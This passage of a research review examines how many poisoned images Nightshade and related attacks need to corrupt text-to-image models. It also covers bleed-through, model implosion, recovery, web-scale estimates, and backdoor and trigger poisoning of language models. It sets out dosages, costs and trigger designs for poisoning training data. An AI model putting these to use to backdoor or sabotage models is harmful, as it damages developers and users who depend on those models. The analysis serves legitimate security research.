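Their control group is perhaps the most useful part for judging the Nightshade figures. With 125 ordinary dirty-label images per concept, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed 85% of the time in the matching test. In the Nightshade paper, the same success rate took 750 dirty-label images. The counts differ by a factor of six, but the shares of the update are close:

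$$\frac{125}{12{,}500} = 1\% \qquad \frac{750}{100{,}000} = 0.75\%$$

The experiments with training from scratch agree almost as well. Wu and colleagues trained one Stable Diffusion 1.5 model on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 mislabelled images (0.1% of the data) for each of the 25 concepts, and measured a success rate of 97%. In the Nightshade paper, 1,000 dirty-label images in a million pairs, also 0.1%, achieved a 92% success rate.

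This comparison is loose because the models and kinds of poison are not identical, but it suggests that the number of poisoned images means little without the size of the training run. The figure of about 100 images applies to an update on 100,000 (or 50,000) images and is not a fixed number for image generators in general.

Wu and colleagues also found that their altered pictures were somewhat more effective than ordinary dirty-label pictures. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 they scored between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset and the captioning software, against 83% to 92% for unaltered ones. Wu and colleagues think this is because the alteration raises the model's error on the picture, which makes each training step adjust the parameters more. If so, part of Nightshade's strength might come from the alteration itself, as well as from the careful choice of captions and targets. But the advantage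 almost disappeared on SDXL and reversed slightly on FLUX, and Glaze-style alterations gave no such benefit in the earlier tests, so this effect is probably minor.

### Results from other groups

No outside group appears to have published an attempt to repeat Nightshade's main experiment. Several have run related experiments, using widely varying amounts of poisoned data.

At the low end, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, trained Stable Diffusion 2 to produce hateful memes in response to harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat". Twenty mismatched image-caption pairs were enough in every case, and five in some. The group, based mainly at the CISPA research centre in Germany, had no connection with the Chicago laboratory, so the result is independent evidence that a few mismatched pairs can change what a model generates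 for a common word.

However, the attackers in this study controlled the training. They trained only on the poisoned pairs, with no clean pictures to counteract them, and in the main experiments they went through the whole set 40 times, so twenty images produced 800 exposures. An artist who posts pictures on the web has no such control, so five or twenty images is best read as a minimum under ideal conditions.

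*Silent Branding Attack* (2025), which describes how to make SDXL insert a logo into its pictures without any special word in the prompt, is at the high end. In its experiments, 25%, 50% or 100% of the training images carried the logo. Those shares are hundreds of times higher than Nightshade's, but the aim is also much broader, since the logo has to appear in pictures of many different subjects. When the logo was tied to a particular word, such as "backpack", a low share of poisoned images was enough. This supports the argument that an attack on one concept has to compete only with the images for that concept.

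Other researchers have begun to use Nightshade as a baseline. *Customization under Fire* (2026) includes it among seven existing methods in tests on LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt a base model to a particular style or subject. Nightshade was built to poison base models, whereas people make LoRAs from small collections of images, so results on LoRAs would not show whether it works on a base model.

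The whole field lacks large experiments. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) observes that attacks on text-to-image models mostly concern fine-tuning, and it counts Nightshade among them. That description fits three of the four models Nightshade was tested on, if "fine-tuning" includes updates to a base model. Cost is the obvious reason large experiments are rare. Wu and colleagues in Chicago needed about ten days on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, to train even one small model from scratch. Few universities could afford to train a commercial-sized model once, let alone once for each number of poisoned images they wanted to test.

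The figures of 50, 100 and 200 also count only images that a model trains on with their captions intact. If scrapers collected one in ten of the poisoned images that artists posted, artists would have to post ten times as many, and even more if their tags varied or the trainer discarded some of the images.

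## Spread to related concepts and failure of the whole model

Poisoning one word also damages the images a model produces for related words, an effect Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. If a model drew cats for "dog", a company might use software to replace "dog" with "big puppy" in every prompt. Shan and colleagues found that this defence would fail because the poison also affects related phrases.

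### How far the damage reaches

Shan and colleagues measured how closely two concepts are related by the straight-line distance between their text encodings. They counted concepts less than 4.8 apart as related, a threshold based on the distances between synonyms. They then poisoned SDXL and recorded the attack success rate for the target and about 2,000 other concepts.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned images | 200 poisoned images | 300 poisoned images |
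|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The bottom row shows no detectable damage, since unpoisoned models also failed up to 8% of the time. So an attack with 100 images ruins most pictures for about 18 neighbouring concepts and some pictures for another 52, but has no detectable effect on over 96% of the vocabulary.

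These figures may be a little too high for the nearest concepts. CLIP could easily mistake a good picture of a husky for another kind of dog, and Shan and colleagues give no failure rate for near-synonyms on a clean model. But these mistakes would not become more common with more poison, whereas the rate at distances of 6 to 9 rises from 22% to 55%.

Replacing a poisoned word such as "dog" with a near-synonym fails because bleed-through does the most damage to the words closest in meaning. Words distant enough in meaning to be safe won't produce an image of a dog. A longer description, such as "a four-legged pet that barks", avoids all the near-synonyms and might work better, but Shan and colleagues did not try one.

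### Why neighbouring words suffer

Much of the spread follows from how cross-attention handles text. It computes a token's key by multiplying the token's encoding $e$ by a matrix $W$, which training adjusts, and it computes the values in the same way with another matrix. If poisoned images change the matrix by $\Delta W$, the key for "dog" changes by $\Delta W e_{\text{dog}}$. The key for "puppy" changes by

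$$\Delta W e_{\text{puppy}} = \Delta W e_{\text{dog}} + \Delta W (e_{\text{puppy}} - e_{\text{dog}})$$

When the two encodings are close, the last term is small, so "puppy" undergoes nearly the same change as "dog" even if no poisoned caption mentions puppies. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024) reports that words with more similar encodings have more similar cross-attention maps, which fits this account.

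However, closeness between words cannot be the only way the poison spreads. Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" in SDXL with 200 images, then prompted the model for "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist. The model produced the wrong image, although the prompt contained neither the poisoned phrase nor anything close to it. Prompts for a dragon also failed, while prompts for Van Gogh's style still worked. "Dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart in the text encoder's space, so the effect probably spread through similarities between the images. Dragons and Whelan's paintings look like much of what people caption as fantasy art, and training also adjusts the parameters that process image features.

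The Whelan example is only a few pictures, but Shan and colleagues also ran a larger test with 195 artists and the styles they are known for. They poisoned a style such as cubism and then prompted the model with an artist's name alone, as in "a painting by Picasso". With 100 poisoned images, the success rate on artists' names was 77–81% across all four models, and with 200 it was 91–96%. Artists who poison the name of their genre can therefore disrupt imitations of one another, as well as imitations of artists who took no part and may not have wanted to.

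Poisoners can widen the spread by choosing captions less strictly. In a variant of the attack, Shan and colleagues took the 5,000 captions closest in meaning to the target, whether or not they contained the word, so an attack on "dog" would include some captions about puppies or hounds. With 100 images, this raised the success rate from 69% to 78% at distances of 3 to 6, and from 22% to 32% at distances of 6 to 9. The rate on the target fell by one or two points. Elsewhere in the paper, results for the same set-up differ by up to five points, so the gains are probably real but their exact size is uncertain.

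### Evidence from outside Chicago

Wu and colleagues at the CISPA research centre also found that poisoning spreads to prompts the attacker did not target, and they identified conceptual similarity as an important cause. Their attack had a different purpose and design, so this spread is unlikely to be specific to Nightshade.

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, included a small imitation of Nightshade in a study of attacks on text encoders. They trained a model on 100 dirty-label pictures from a collection of pet photographs, with "dog" as the poisoned word and "cat" as the destination. Then they measured how far the encoding of each prompt had drifted:

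$$\text{drift} = 1 - \cos\left(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\, f_{\text{poisoned}}(x)\right)$$

Here $f$ is the text encoder before or after the attack and $x$ is the prompt. Prompts about dogs drifted most, prompts about cats drifted less, and unrelated prompts hardly drifted.

The drift in "cat" suggests that an attack also disturbs the destination concept, which Shan and colleagues did not examine separately. But this is weak evidence about ordinary base models, because trainers normally keep the text encoder fixed. With a fixed encoder, this measure would be zero for every prompt, and any spread would have to happen in the denoising network.

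### Several attacks on one model

Attacks on unrelated concepts can work in the same model. Shan and colleagues poisoned a model with 100 images that made it draw cats for "dog" and 100 that made it use impressionism for "fantasy art". When a prompt contained both terms, the model drew a cat in a roughly impressionist style. Image owners can therefore poison different concepts without coordinating or interfering with one another's attacks, at least while only a few do so.

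Image generators usually form the coarse features of a picture first, such as those of a medium-sized animal, and add the details that make it a dog later. Shan and colleagues reasoned that each attack might slightly damage the coarse features that many concepts share, and that enough attacks on different concepts could break the whole model. To test this, they chose nouns at random from the training data and poisoned each with 100 images.

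They judged the results by two standard measures. The CLIP alignment score is the cosine similarity between CLIP's encoding of a picture and its encoding of the prompt, so a higher score means a better match. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares a whole set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network extracts a list of features from every picture, and the formula compares the averages and the spread of those features in the two sets:

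$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the feature means for real and generated pictures, and $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices, which describe how the features vary together. $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID is zero when the two sets have the same means and covariances, and a higher FID is worse.

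Shan and colleagues had each model generate 20,000 pictures from the captions in MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Chen and Zhu point out that an average over such general prompts can hide severe damage to a few words. A large fall in the average therefore indicates widespread damage.

| SDXL model | Poisoned images | Share of the update | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
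| Clean | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 poisoned concepts | 10,000 | 9% (or 17%) | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 poisoned concepts | 25,000 | 20% (or 33%) | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 poisoned concepts | 50,000 | 33% (or 50%) | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| *For comparison:* AttnGAN, a generator from 2017 | – | – | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| *For comparison:* random noise | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL did worse than AttnGAN, and its alignment score had fallen about 70% of the way from a clean model's score to the score for random noise. Prompts that nobody had attacked, such as "a person" and "a painting", produced visibly worse pictures. With 500 to 1,000 poisoned concepts, the pictures looked like noise. This general failure is called model implosion.

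One hundred images per concept sounds modest, but the total is large. For 250 concepts, the share of poison in the update was

$$\frac{25{,}000}{25{,}000 + 100{,}000} = 20\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{25{,}000}{25{,}000 + 50{,}000} \approx 33\%$$

depending on which of the paper's two figures for the clean images is right. That is a huge share for scraped data. It is also in the range that people had long thought necessary to ruin a classifier, so implosion on SDXL is much less surprising than the success of 100 images against a single word.

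The attack on the model trained from scratch is more impressive. Although it took twice as many poisoned concepts to reach an alignment score of 0.24, with an FID of 36.1, the 50,000 poisoned images were mixed with a million clean ones and made up only about 5% of the training set.

Part of the reason may be that the model had no earlier training. The number of poisoned concepts may matter too. Poison made up about 9% of the training data both for SDXL with 100 poisoned concepts (using the larger clean set) and for the small model with 1,000, yet the alignment score fell by 0.06 in SDXL and by 0.09 in the small model. The two models are very different, so this only weakly suggests that spreading poison over many concepts does more harm than concentrating it on a few. Shan and colleagues did not vary the number of concepts while holding the total amount of poison fixed, which would have settled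 the question.

### A theory of implosion

Shan and colleagues left the cause of implosion to later work. Ding and colleagues tried to explain it with a simplified model of cross-attention, because the real mechanism has many layers and varies between image generators.

Ding and colleagues' model replaces cross-attention with a matching problem between two graphs, or networks of points. In the text graph, each point is the encoding of a caption, and the line between two points is weighted by their similarity. The image graph is built the same way from pictures. Learning to draw from prompts then means finding a rule that matches each point in the text graph to a suitable point in the image graph. Because the training pairs are examples of correct matches, they call the problem supervised graph alignment.

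The matching follows two principles. A caption should go with a picture it resembles, as measured by CLIP. Captions that are close together should also go with pictures that are close together, so if "dog" and "puppy" are neighbours, their pictures should be too.

Poisoned pairs break both principles. To measure how badly a training set $\mathcal{T}$ of $N$ pairs breaks them, Ding and colleagues define its Alignment Difficulty, or AD:

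$$AD(\mathcal{T}) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i D(x_i, y_i) + \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\left| D_{\text{img}}(x_i, x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i, y_k)\right|$$

The pictures are $x$ and the captions are $y$. $D$ is the distance between a picture and its caption, $D_{\text{img}}$ the distance between two pictures, and $D_{\text{txt}}$ the distance between two captions. All three range from 0 to 1. The weight $\alpha$, which Ding and colleagues set to 0.8, controls how much each principle counts.

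A picture of a cat with the caption "dog" adds to the first sum because the picture and caption do not match. It also adds to the second sum when the formula compares it with a correctly captioned picture of a cat, since the pictures are close but their captions are far apart. The same happens when the formula compares it with a correctly captioned picture of a dog, since the captions are close but the pictures are far apart. A high AD is supposed to mean that the network would need more capacity to learn the data.

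Poisoning only one concept raises the AD slightly, by at most about $\alpha\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of poisoned images in the training set. When $\rho$ is 1%, this limit is about 0.008. Ding and colleagues conjecture that the network therefore learns the false association as easily as it would have learned the true one, and that other concepts are unaffected.

They prove that the AD can rise with the number of poisoned concepts, but only in a tidy imaginary world. Every concept there has the same number of pictures, $n$. Two pictures or captions have a distance of 0 if they belong to the same concept and 1 if they do not. The poisoner replaces $m$ pictures in each of $C_P$ concepts and sends every concept to a different destination. The AD of clean data is then zero, and the AD of poisoned data is at least

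$$\frac{\alpha m C_P}{N} + \frac{4(1-\alpha)\,m(n-m)\,C_P}{N^2}$$

Both terms grow with $C_P$, but the first is much larger. If a training set has 1,000 concepts with 50 images each, and someone replaces 40 images in each of 500 concepts, the first term is 0.32 and the second is about 0.00006. The first term is $\alpha$ times the share of poisoned images (here 40%), so the theorem is close to a tautology about poisoned images adding false labels. It gives almost no reason to think that 20,000 poisoned images do more harm when they are spread over many concepts.

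Ding and colleagues' explanation of implosion is a second conjecture. They argue that with enough poisoned concepts, each word becomes tied to its own pictures, to those of its destination and to those of other concepts entangled with either. Once the AD exceeds what the network can learn, the network produces a weighted average of all these pictures, and an average of chandeliers, bicycles and fish has no recognizable subject. The conjecture depends on the limits of real networks, because a perfectly trained network would reproduce the mixture instead of averaging it. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the AD at which a given model would fail.

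### How well the theory fits the experiments

Ding and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.5, updating it on 50,000 images with 40 poisoned images for each affected concept. They call this weak poisoning, which is fair for each concept but not for the total, since 40% of the images are poisoned when 500 concepts are affected. They made the clean-label images with Nightshade's released code. They measured accuracy as the share of pictures with a CLIP score above 0.236, a threshold chosen so that 90% of a clean model's pictures would pass.

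| Poisoned concepts | Share of poison | Dirty-label: AD | Dirty-label: accuracy on unpoisoned concepts | Clean-label: AD | Clean-label: accuracy on unpoisoned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 90% | 0.441 | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 66% | 0.446 | 72% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 44% | 0.453 | 62% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 34% | 0.465 | 55% |

Poisoning clearly damaged unpoisoned concepts, and within each kind of poison the damage grew with the AD. In cross-attention maps for "seashell" and "balloon", which were unrelated to any poisoned concept, the object's outline dissolved into scattered noise. When a prompt named two objects, such as a dog wearing a hat, the maps for both words looked nearly the same, so the network could apparently no longer tell the words apart. This supports the idea that implosion is a failure of cross-attention. But "implosion" is a strong word for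 what Nightshade's own images did here, since more than half of the pictures from the clean-label model still passed the accuracy test even with 40% poison.

AD predicts damage less well when comparing the two kinds of poison. Clean-label images for 500 concepts had a slightly lower AD than dirty-label images for 100 concepts (0.465 against 0.470) but did more damage. This is probably because Ding and colleagues computed the distances with CLIP, whereas Nightshade's alterations are designed to fool the generator's image encoder. If CLIP still encodes an altered picture of a dog as a dog, AD will miss much of the mismatch that the generator trains on.

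The measurements also differ slightly from the proof. In the proof, the second sum of the AD rises as more concepts are poisoned. In the measured data, it fell slightly for both kinds of poison, so the measured rise in AD comes entirely from the first sum. Ding and colleagues suggest that the second sum didn't rise because randomly chosen destinations pull in different directions and partly cancel, and because ordinary web data is already disorderly.

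Other models reacted differently to the same data. With 100 concepts poisoned by dirty labels, the share of pictures that passed both the accuracy test and a test of visual appeal fell from 88% to 58% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 88% to 50% on SDXL, and from 89% to 18% on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Many of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 were a single block of colour, yet 85% of its output still passed the accuracy test. A CLIP score on its own can clearly miss a ruined picture. (Ding and colleagues avoided FID because several studies had found it a poor guide to visual quality, but the alignment scores in the Nightshade paper point the same way as its FID results.)

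Tests on CIFAR-10, a smaller dataset of tiny pictures in only ten categories, help to separate the effect of the amount of poison from that of the number of concepts poisoned. When Ding and colleagues poisoned eight categories, about a third of the training pairs were false, but the model still drew the other two categories correctly 87% of the time, against 96% for a clean model. A large share of poison therefore does not always cause implosion. The results were erratic, though, since poisoning just two categories cut accuracy on the other eight to 62%.

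In a test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, researchers updated a model on 5,000 pictures from 100 categories. When ten of those categories were poisoned, making up 10% of the update, accuracy on unpoisoned categories fell only from 73.5% to 72%. It fell to 57% when half of the update was poisoned, and to 19% when all of it was. The amount of poison a model can withstand evidently varies a great deal with the data, and no single number of poisoned concepts marks the point of failure.

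Accumulated bleed-through may be a simpler explanation for part of the implosion, and possibly much of it. If the nouns in these experiments lie about as close together as the 2,000 concepts in the bleed-through test, then poisoning 500 of them gives a typical unpoisoned word four or five poisoned neighbours within a distance of 6, and another 13 within a distance of 9. In the bleed-through test, a single attack with 100 images spoiled 69% of pictures at distances of 3 to 6 and 22% at distances of 6 to 9. Ding and colleagues used fewer images per concept, but the effects of so many poisoned neighbours could add up. They found that 78% of their unpoisoned nouns had no synonym in the pool from which they drew the poisoned ones. This rules out the closest relatives of those nouns, but not the many words at a moderate distance.

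The theory might also apply to newer generators that have no separate cross-attention layers. *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) shows that the joint attention in models such as Stable Diffusion 3 still contains a part that links text to image. However, Ding and colleagues did not test any such model.

### Recovering a poisoned model

Further training on clean images is the obvious way to repair an imploded model. Ding and colleagues tried it on the Stable Diffusion 1.5 model in which a clean-label attack had targeted 500 concepts, and whose accuracy over all concepts was 57%. Training on 10,000 clean images raised accuracy to 70%, but another 20,000 raised it only to 73%. The 30,000 clean images, one and a half times the number of poisoned ones, restored only half of the lost accuracy.

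They conclude that the practical remedy is to restore the last version of the model saved before the attack. Shan and colleagues had reached a similar view, because methods for making a model forget particular training data do not yet work well at this scale. A company could train on far more than 30,000 clean images, but it would have little reason to, since restoring a saved version takes almost no effort.

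Reverting to the version from before a poisoned update discards whatever the model learned from the clean part of that update. The poisoned images remain in the collected data, so the company has to remove them or leave out the whole batch before it trains again. A model trained from scratch on poisoned data has no clean earlier version, so the company can only go back to the previous model, if there is one.

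The company also has to notice the problem. A model that produces noise for every prompt would be hard to miss. But a model that fails only on "dog" and related concepts could pass a general quality check and go through several more updates before anyone complained. By then, going back to the last clean version would mean losing much more work.

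## Whether the effect would survive web-scale training data

The largest of these experiments used only about a million clean pairs. LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B that is popular for training image generators, has 600 million, and a hundred poisoned images would be about 0.00002% of it. Whether so few could have an effect depends partly on how many of the other images relate to the targeted word.

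### How few pictures most words have

Shan and colleagues searched the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, which contain 22,833 valid English words, and treated every noun as a possible concept. A noun's word frequency is the share of captions that contain it. For "dog" this is about 0.1%, or roughly 600,000 pictures. More than 92% of the nouns fall below 0.04%, or 240,000 pictures.

The word frequency of "dog" leaves out pictures captioned only as puppies or hounds, which also help a model learn what dogs look like. Semantic frequency also counts captions that contain related words, meaning words whose text encodings are less than 4.8 apart. More than 92% of nouns have a semantic frequency below 0.2%, and the highest for any noun is 4.17%.

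Shan and colleagues call this thin coverage concept sparsity, and they estimate that a typical concept has thousands of training pictures. That may be right for most nouns in a dictionary, but it is too low for the words people type in prompts. In their sample of ten common words from Midjourney prompts, the counts ranged from about 52,000 captions for "alien" to 1.3 million for "night".

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a search for 4,029 concepts across several image-text datasets. A pair counted only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging program recognised the concept in the picture. Over two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent. Concept frequencies were strongly correlated between datasets, even though the datasets had been collected and filtered differently, so the scarcity probably comes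 from the web itself and would affect private collections too. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same scarcity as an obstacle for attackers. In a collection of about a million pairs, over half of the ImageNet categories had too few captions for an attack that needed only 30.

None of these counts is exact. A plain caption search for "dragon" counts "dragon fruit" and misses "wyvern." *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a more careful method, which adds synonyms suggested by a language model and keeps a caption only if the word has the intended meaning. The method could change the count for a single word a good deal but the overall pattern very little.

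The words that are easiest to poison, those with few training images, are often ones that generators draw badly even without poison, which limits how much sparsity helps poisoners. Udandarao and colleagues found that the quality of generated images rises with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so each tenfold increase in pictures brings a similar improvement. SDXL and two other generators often failed on the rarest concepts, such as the ocarina, a small wind instrument.

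### The 2% rule

Shan and colleagues also measured how strongly clean pictures compete with poisoned ones. They took the small model trained from scratch, added clean LAION-5B pictures related to the targeted concept, and looked for the number of Nightshade images that would push the attack success rate above 90%. That number grew in a straight line with the related clean data, and on average it was 2% of it. (In a separate test with dirty labels on 15 objects, semantic frequency predicted success better than word frequency did, so it is the better basis for a forecast.)

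A straight line is what one would expect if the gradients of clean pictures partly cancel. Suppose that $n_c$ related clean pictures each push the model towards "dog" with an average strength of $\mu_c$, and $n_p$ poisoned ones push it towards "cat" with an average strength of $\mu_p$. The two sides balance when

$$n_p\,\mu_p = n_c\,\mu_c \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{n_p}{n_c} = \frac{\mu_c}{\mu_p}$$

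A ratio of 0.02 would mean that one poisoned image has as much effect as 50 average clean ones. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the average includes pictures of neighbouring concepts and pictures whose captions mention a dog only in passing.

For a training set of $N$ pairs and a concept with semantic frequency $f$, the rule gives $0.02fN$ poisoned images. The frequencies in the table below are Shan and colleagues' measurements for LAION-Aesthetic, and the last two columns follow from them by multiplication.

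| Concept | Word frequency | Semantic frequency | Related clean images | Poisoned images at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| anime | 0.027% | 0.036% | 216,000 | 4,300 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,600 |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| neon | 0.024% | 0.93% | 5.6 million | 112,000 |
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% | 10.1 million | 203,000 |
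| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

"Neon" appears in slightly fewer captions than "anime" but would take 26 times as many poisoned images, because so many other captions contain words close to it in meaning. For the 92% of nouns with a semantic frequency below 0.2%, the rule gives at most 24,000 poisoned images. It gives about 20,000 for the 121 concepts in the Nightshade experiments. The finished models had learned those concepts from an average of 986,000 clean pictures.

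These numbers are far smaller than the 30 million images that the old figure of 5% would imply for the same dataset, so concept sparsity helps the poisoner greatly. But they are also 14 to 4,000 times the roughly 100 images that Nightshade became known for.

The 2% figure looks a little low even for the small model. Its training data contained an average of 2,260 related clean pictures per concept, and 2% of that is about 45. In the main experiment, 50 Nightshade images brought the success rate only to 70–80%. Perhaps an attack needs a minimum number of images as well as the 2%.

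A bigger worry is that the linear trend may not hold when the training set grows another 600 times. A network that reproduced its training data perfectly would draw a cat for about 2% of dog prompts. To make it fail 90% of the time, the poisoned images would have to outnumber the clean ones by nine to one, which for "dragon" means 5.6 million images instead of 12,500. Small training runs fall well short of perfect reproduction, but a company that trains a large network for a long time may come closer to it. The true number probably lies between the two estimates, which differ by a factor of 450.

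Image generators also work well despite many wrong captions in their training data. Udandarao and colleagues found that in 14.34% of the pairs in LAION-Aesthetic, the caption and picture had no concept in common, though the figure is rough because their tagging program also makes mistakes. Models trained largely on LAION data still generated the right concept more than 92% of the time in Shan and colleagues' tests. Wrong captions alone evidently do little harm at this scale. If 2% of poisoned images can overturn a concept, it must be because the poisoned images are all wrong in the same way.

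As of 2026, no group appears to have tested the rule at a larger scale. Even one run on 10 million pairs, with the poison held at 2%, would show whether the trend starts to depart from a straight line.

### Small updates and large ones

The figure of under 100 images comes from small updates. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of captions, 100,000 new images include only about 100 captioned with the word, so 100 poisoned images can match the clean ones in number. The 600,000 dog pictures in LAION-Aesthetic would outnumber the same 100 poisoned images by 6,000 to one.

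By the 2% rule, a couple of poisoned images should have been enough for such a small update, but they clearly were not. This is a second sign that a minimum number of poisoned images is needed, perhaps because the network must train for a certain number of steps on them before it learns the false association. If the minimum is about 100 and the rule applies above it, the amount of clean data matters for "dragon" only in updates of more than about 5 million images.

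| Clean images in the training run | Related to "dragon" | 2% of those |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 104 | 2 |
| 5 million | 5,200 | 104 |
| 100 million | 104,000 | 2,080 |
| 600 million | 624,000 | 12,480 |
| 2.32 billion (all English pairs in LAION-5B) | 2.4 million | 48,000 |

This calculation combines a rule from training from scratch with a minimum from continued training, and it assumes that every dataset mentions dragons equally often, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful. Still, it suggests that a trainer's vulnerability depends heavily on how much new data goes into each update. Shan and colleagues name NovelAI and Scenario among the companies that continue to train public models for their own purposes. A model updated with a few hundred thousand images at a time would be much easier to poison than one trained on hundreds of millions at once.

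Finding 12,500 different pictures of dragons whose owners are willing to alter them, and getting those pictures into the training set with the right tag, would be much harder than computing the alterations. At 94 seconds per image, one high-end graphics card would take just under two weeks to alter the dragon pictures. The 1,400 images for "alien" would take a day and a half, and the 394,000 for "portrait" about 14 months. A thousand people with suitable cards could alter the dragon pictures in 20 minutes.

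### Cheap attacks on other models

Large datasets have not protected every kind of model from poisoning. Carlini and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do with the expired domains. They replaced some of the images in their own copy of LAION-400M, left the captions unchanged, and trained a CLIP model on the result. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model assign a chosen image to the wrong category in 60% of trials. The same number made Stable Diffusion's safety filter treat a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

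The domains are cheap enough that someone could in theory buy control of more than the 12,500 pictures needed to poison "dragon". Carlini and colleagues calculated that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or about 200,000 images. But the buyer couldn't change the captions, and if they mentioned dragons as often as those in LAION-Aesthetic do, only about 100 of the 200,000 would contain the word. The buyer would have to choose domains by their captions, which would be slower and probably more expensive. Artists who poison their own work would already have the right captions, but only for a small number of pictures.

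Language models provide the most striking evidence that a large training set may offer little protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on datasets ranging from a few billion to 260 billion tokens. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense.

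A hundred such documents did not work, but 250 did, at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data, which made hardly any difference. If image generators behaved the same way for ordinary words, the numbers in the tables above would be far too high, and a few hundred Nightshade images might be enough for a model of any size.

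### Why a rare trigger is easier to poison than a common word

They probably do not behave alike, because Souly and colleagues' trigger appeared almost nowhere except in the poisoned documents. Adding clean text does not counteract the poison, because none of that text shows what should normally follow the trigger. "Dog", however, is in hundreds of thousands of clean captions, most of them attached to pictures of dogs. In the notation used earlier, $n_c$ grows with the dataset for "dog" but stays near zero for the trigger. The CLIP attack had a similar advantage, because hardly anything else in LAION-400M concerned the one image that Carlini and colleagues had chosen.

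Clean data can even make a trigger stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been told to answer in German. Every prompt contained the name Michael, and no list contained any German. With these lists alone, the trained model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists from prompts with other names or no name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

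Clarke and colleagues attribute this to the contrast between poisoned and clean lists. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so the model cannot tell which one goes with the German. Clean lists without the name help the model learn that it is the name. They found the same effect in a small image classifier, where the trigger was a white patch in the corner of handwritten digits. Adding 9,000 clean digits to 500 poisoned ones raised the rate of triggered mistakes from 9.8% to 60.5%.

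Clean pictures of dogs cannot help Nightshade in this way, because their captions contain the same word as the captions of the poisoned pictures. When Clarke and colleagues removed the name from the poisoned lists, the effect disappeared.

Even with a trigger, diffusion models may need larger doses than language models. *TooBad* (2026) describes a trigger attack on diffusion models that succeeded 68.4% of the time when 0.2% of the training data was poisoned, and 93% of the time at 1%. The older methods in the comparison failed completely at every dose between 0.1% and 1%. Poisoning 0.2% of LAION-Aesthetic would take 1.2 million images. An attack might need a different number if success depends more on the number of poisoned images than on their share of the data, and these results do not separate the two.

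Language-model attacks that use no trigger are a closer comparison for Nightshade. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, mixed short texts favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, into the training data. They trained models of five sizes and measured how much more often each preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did. They used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so one can estimate how many poisoned tokens each model saw.

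| Model size (parameters) | Share of poisoned tokens | Poisoned tokens (estimate) | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The larger model shifted about as much as the smaller one when it was trained on a similar number of poisoned tokens, even though they made up a tenth as large a share of its data. So the number of poisoned tokens can matter more than their share even without a trigger. This more likely depends on a lack of competing data, and the web presumably contains little text on whether Citroëns are better than Renaults. An artist who poisons an obscure term may be in a similar position, but not one who poisons a common term like "dog".

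Poisoned text about well-known facts should face much more competition from clean text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) reports on language models that were trained further on false statements, after which a model might output the claim that ice hockey is played with a ball. As the share of poison grew, the models steadily gave more false answers in place of correct ones, though the answer on an individual fact often flipped suddenly. This fits the idea that the balance of true and false text matters. But the number of poisoned texts presumably grew along with their share, so the result is only weak evidence about web-scale data.

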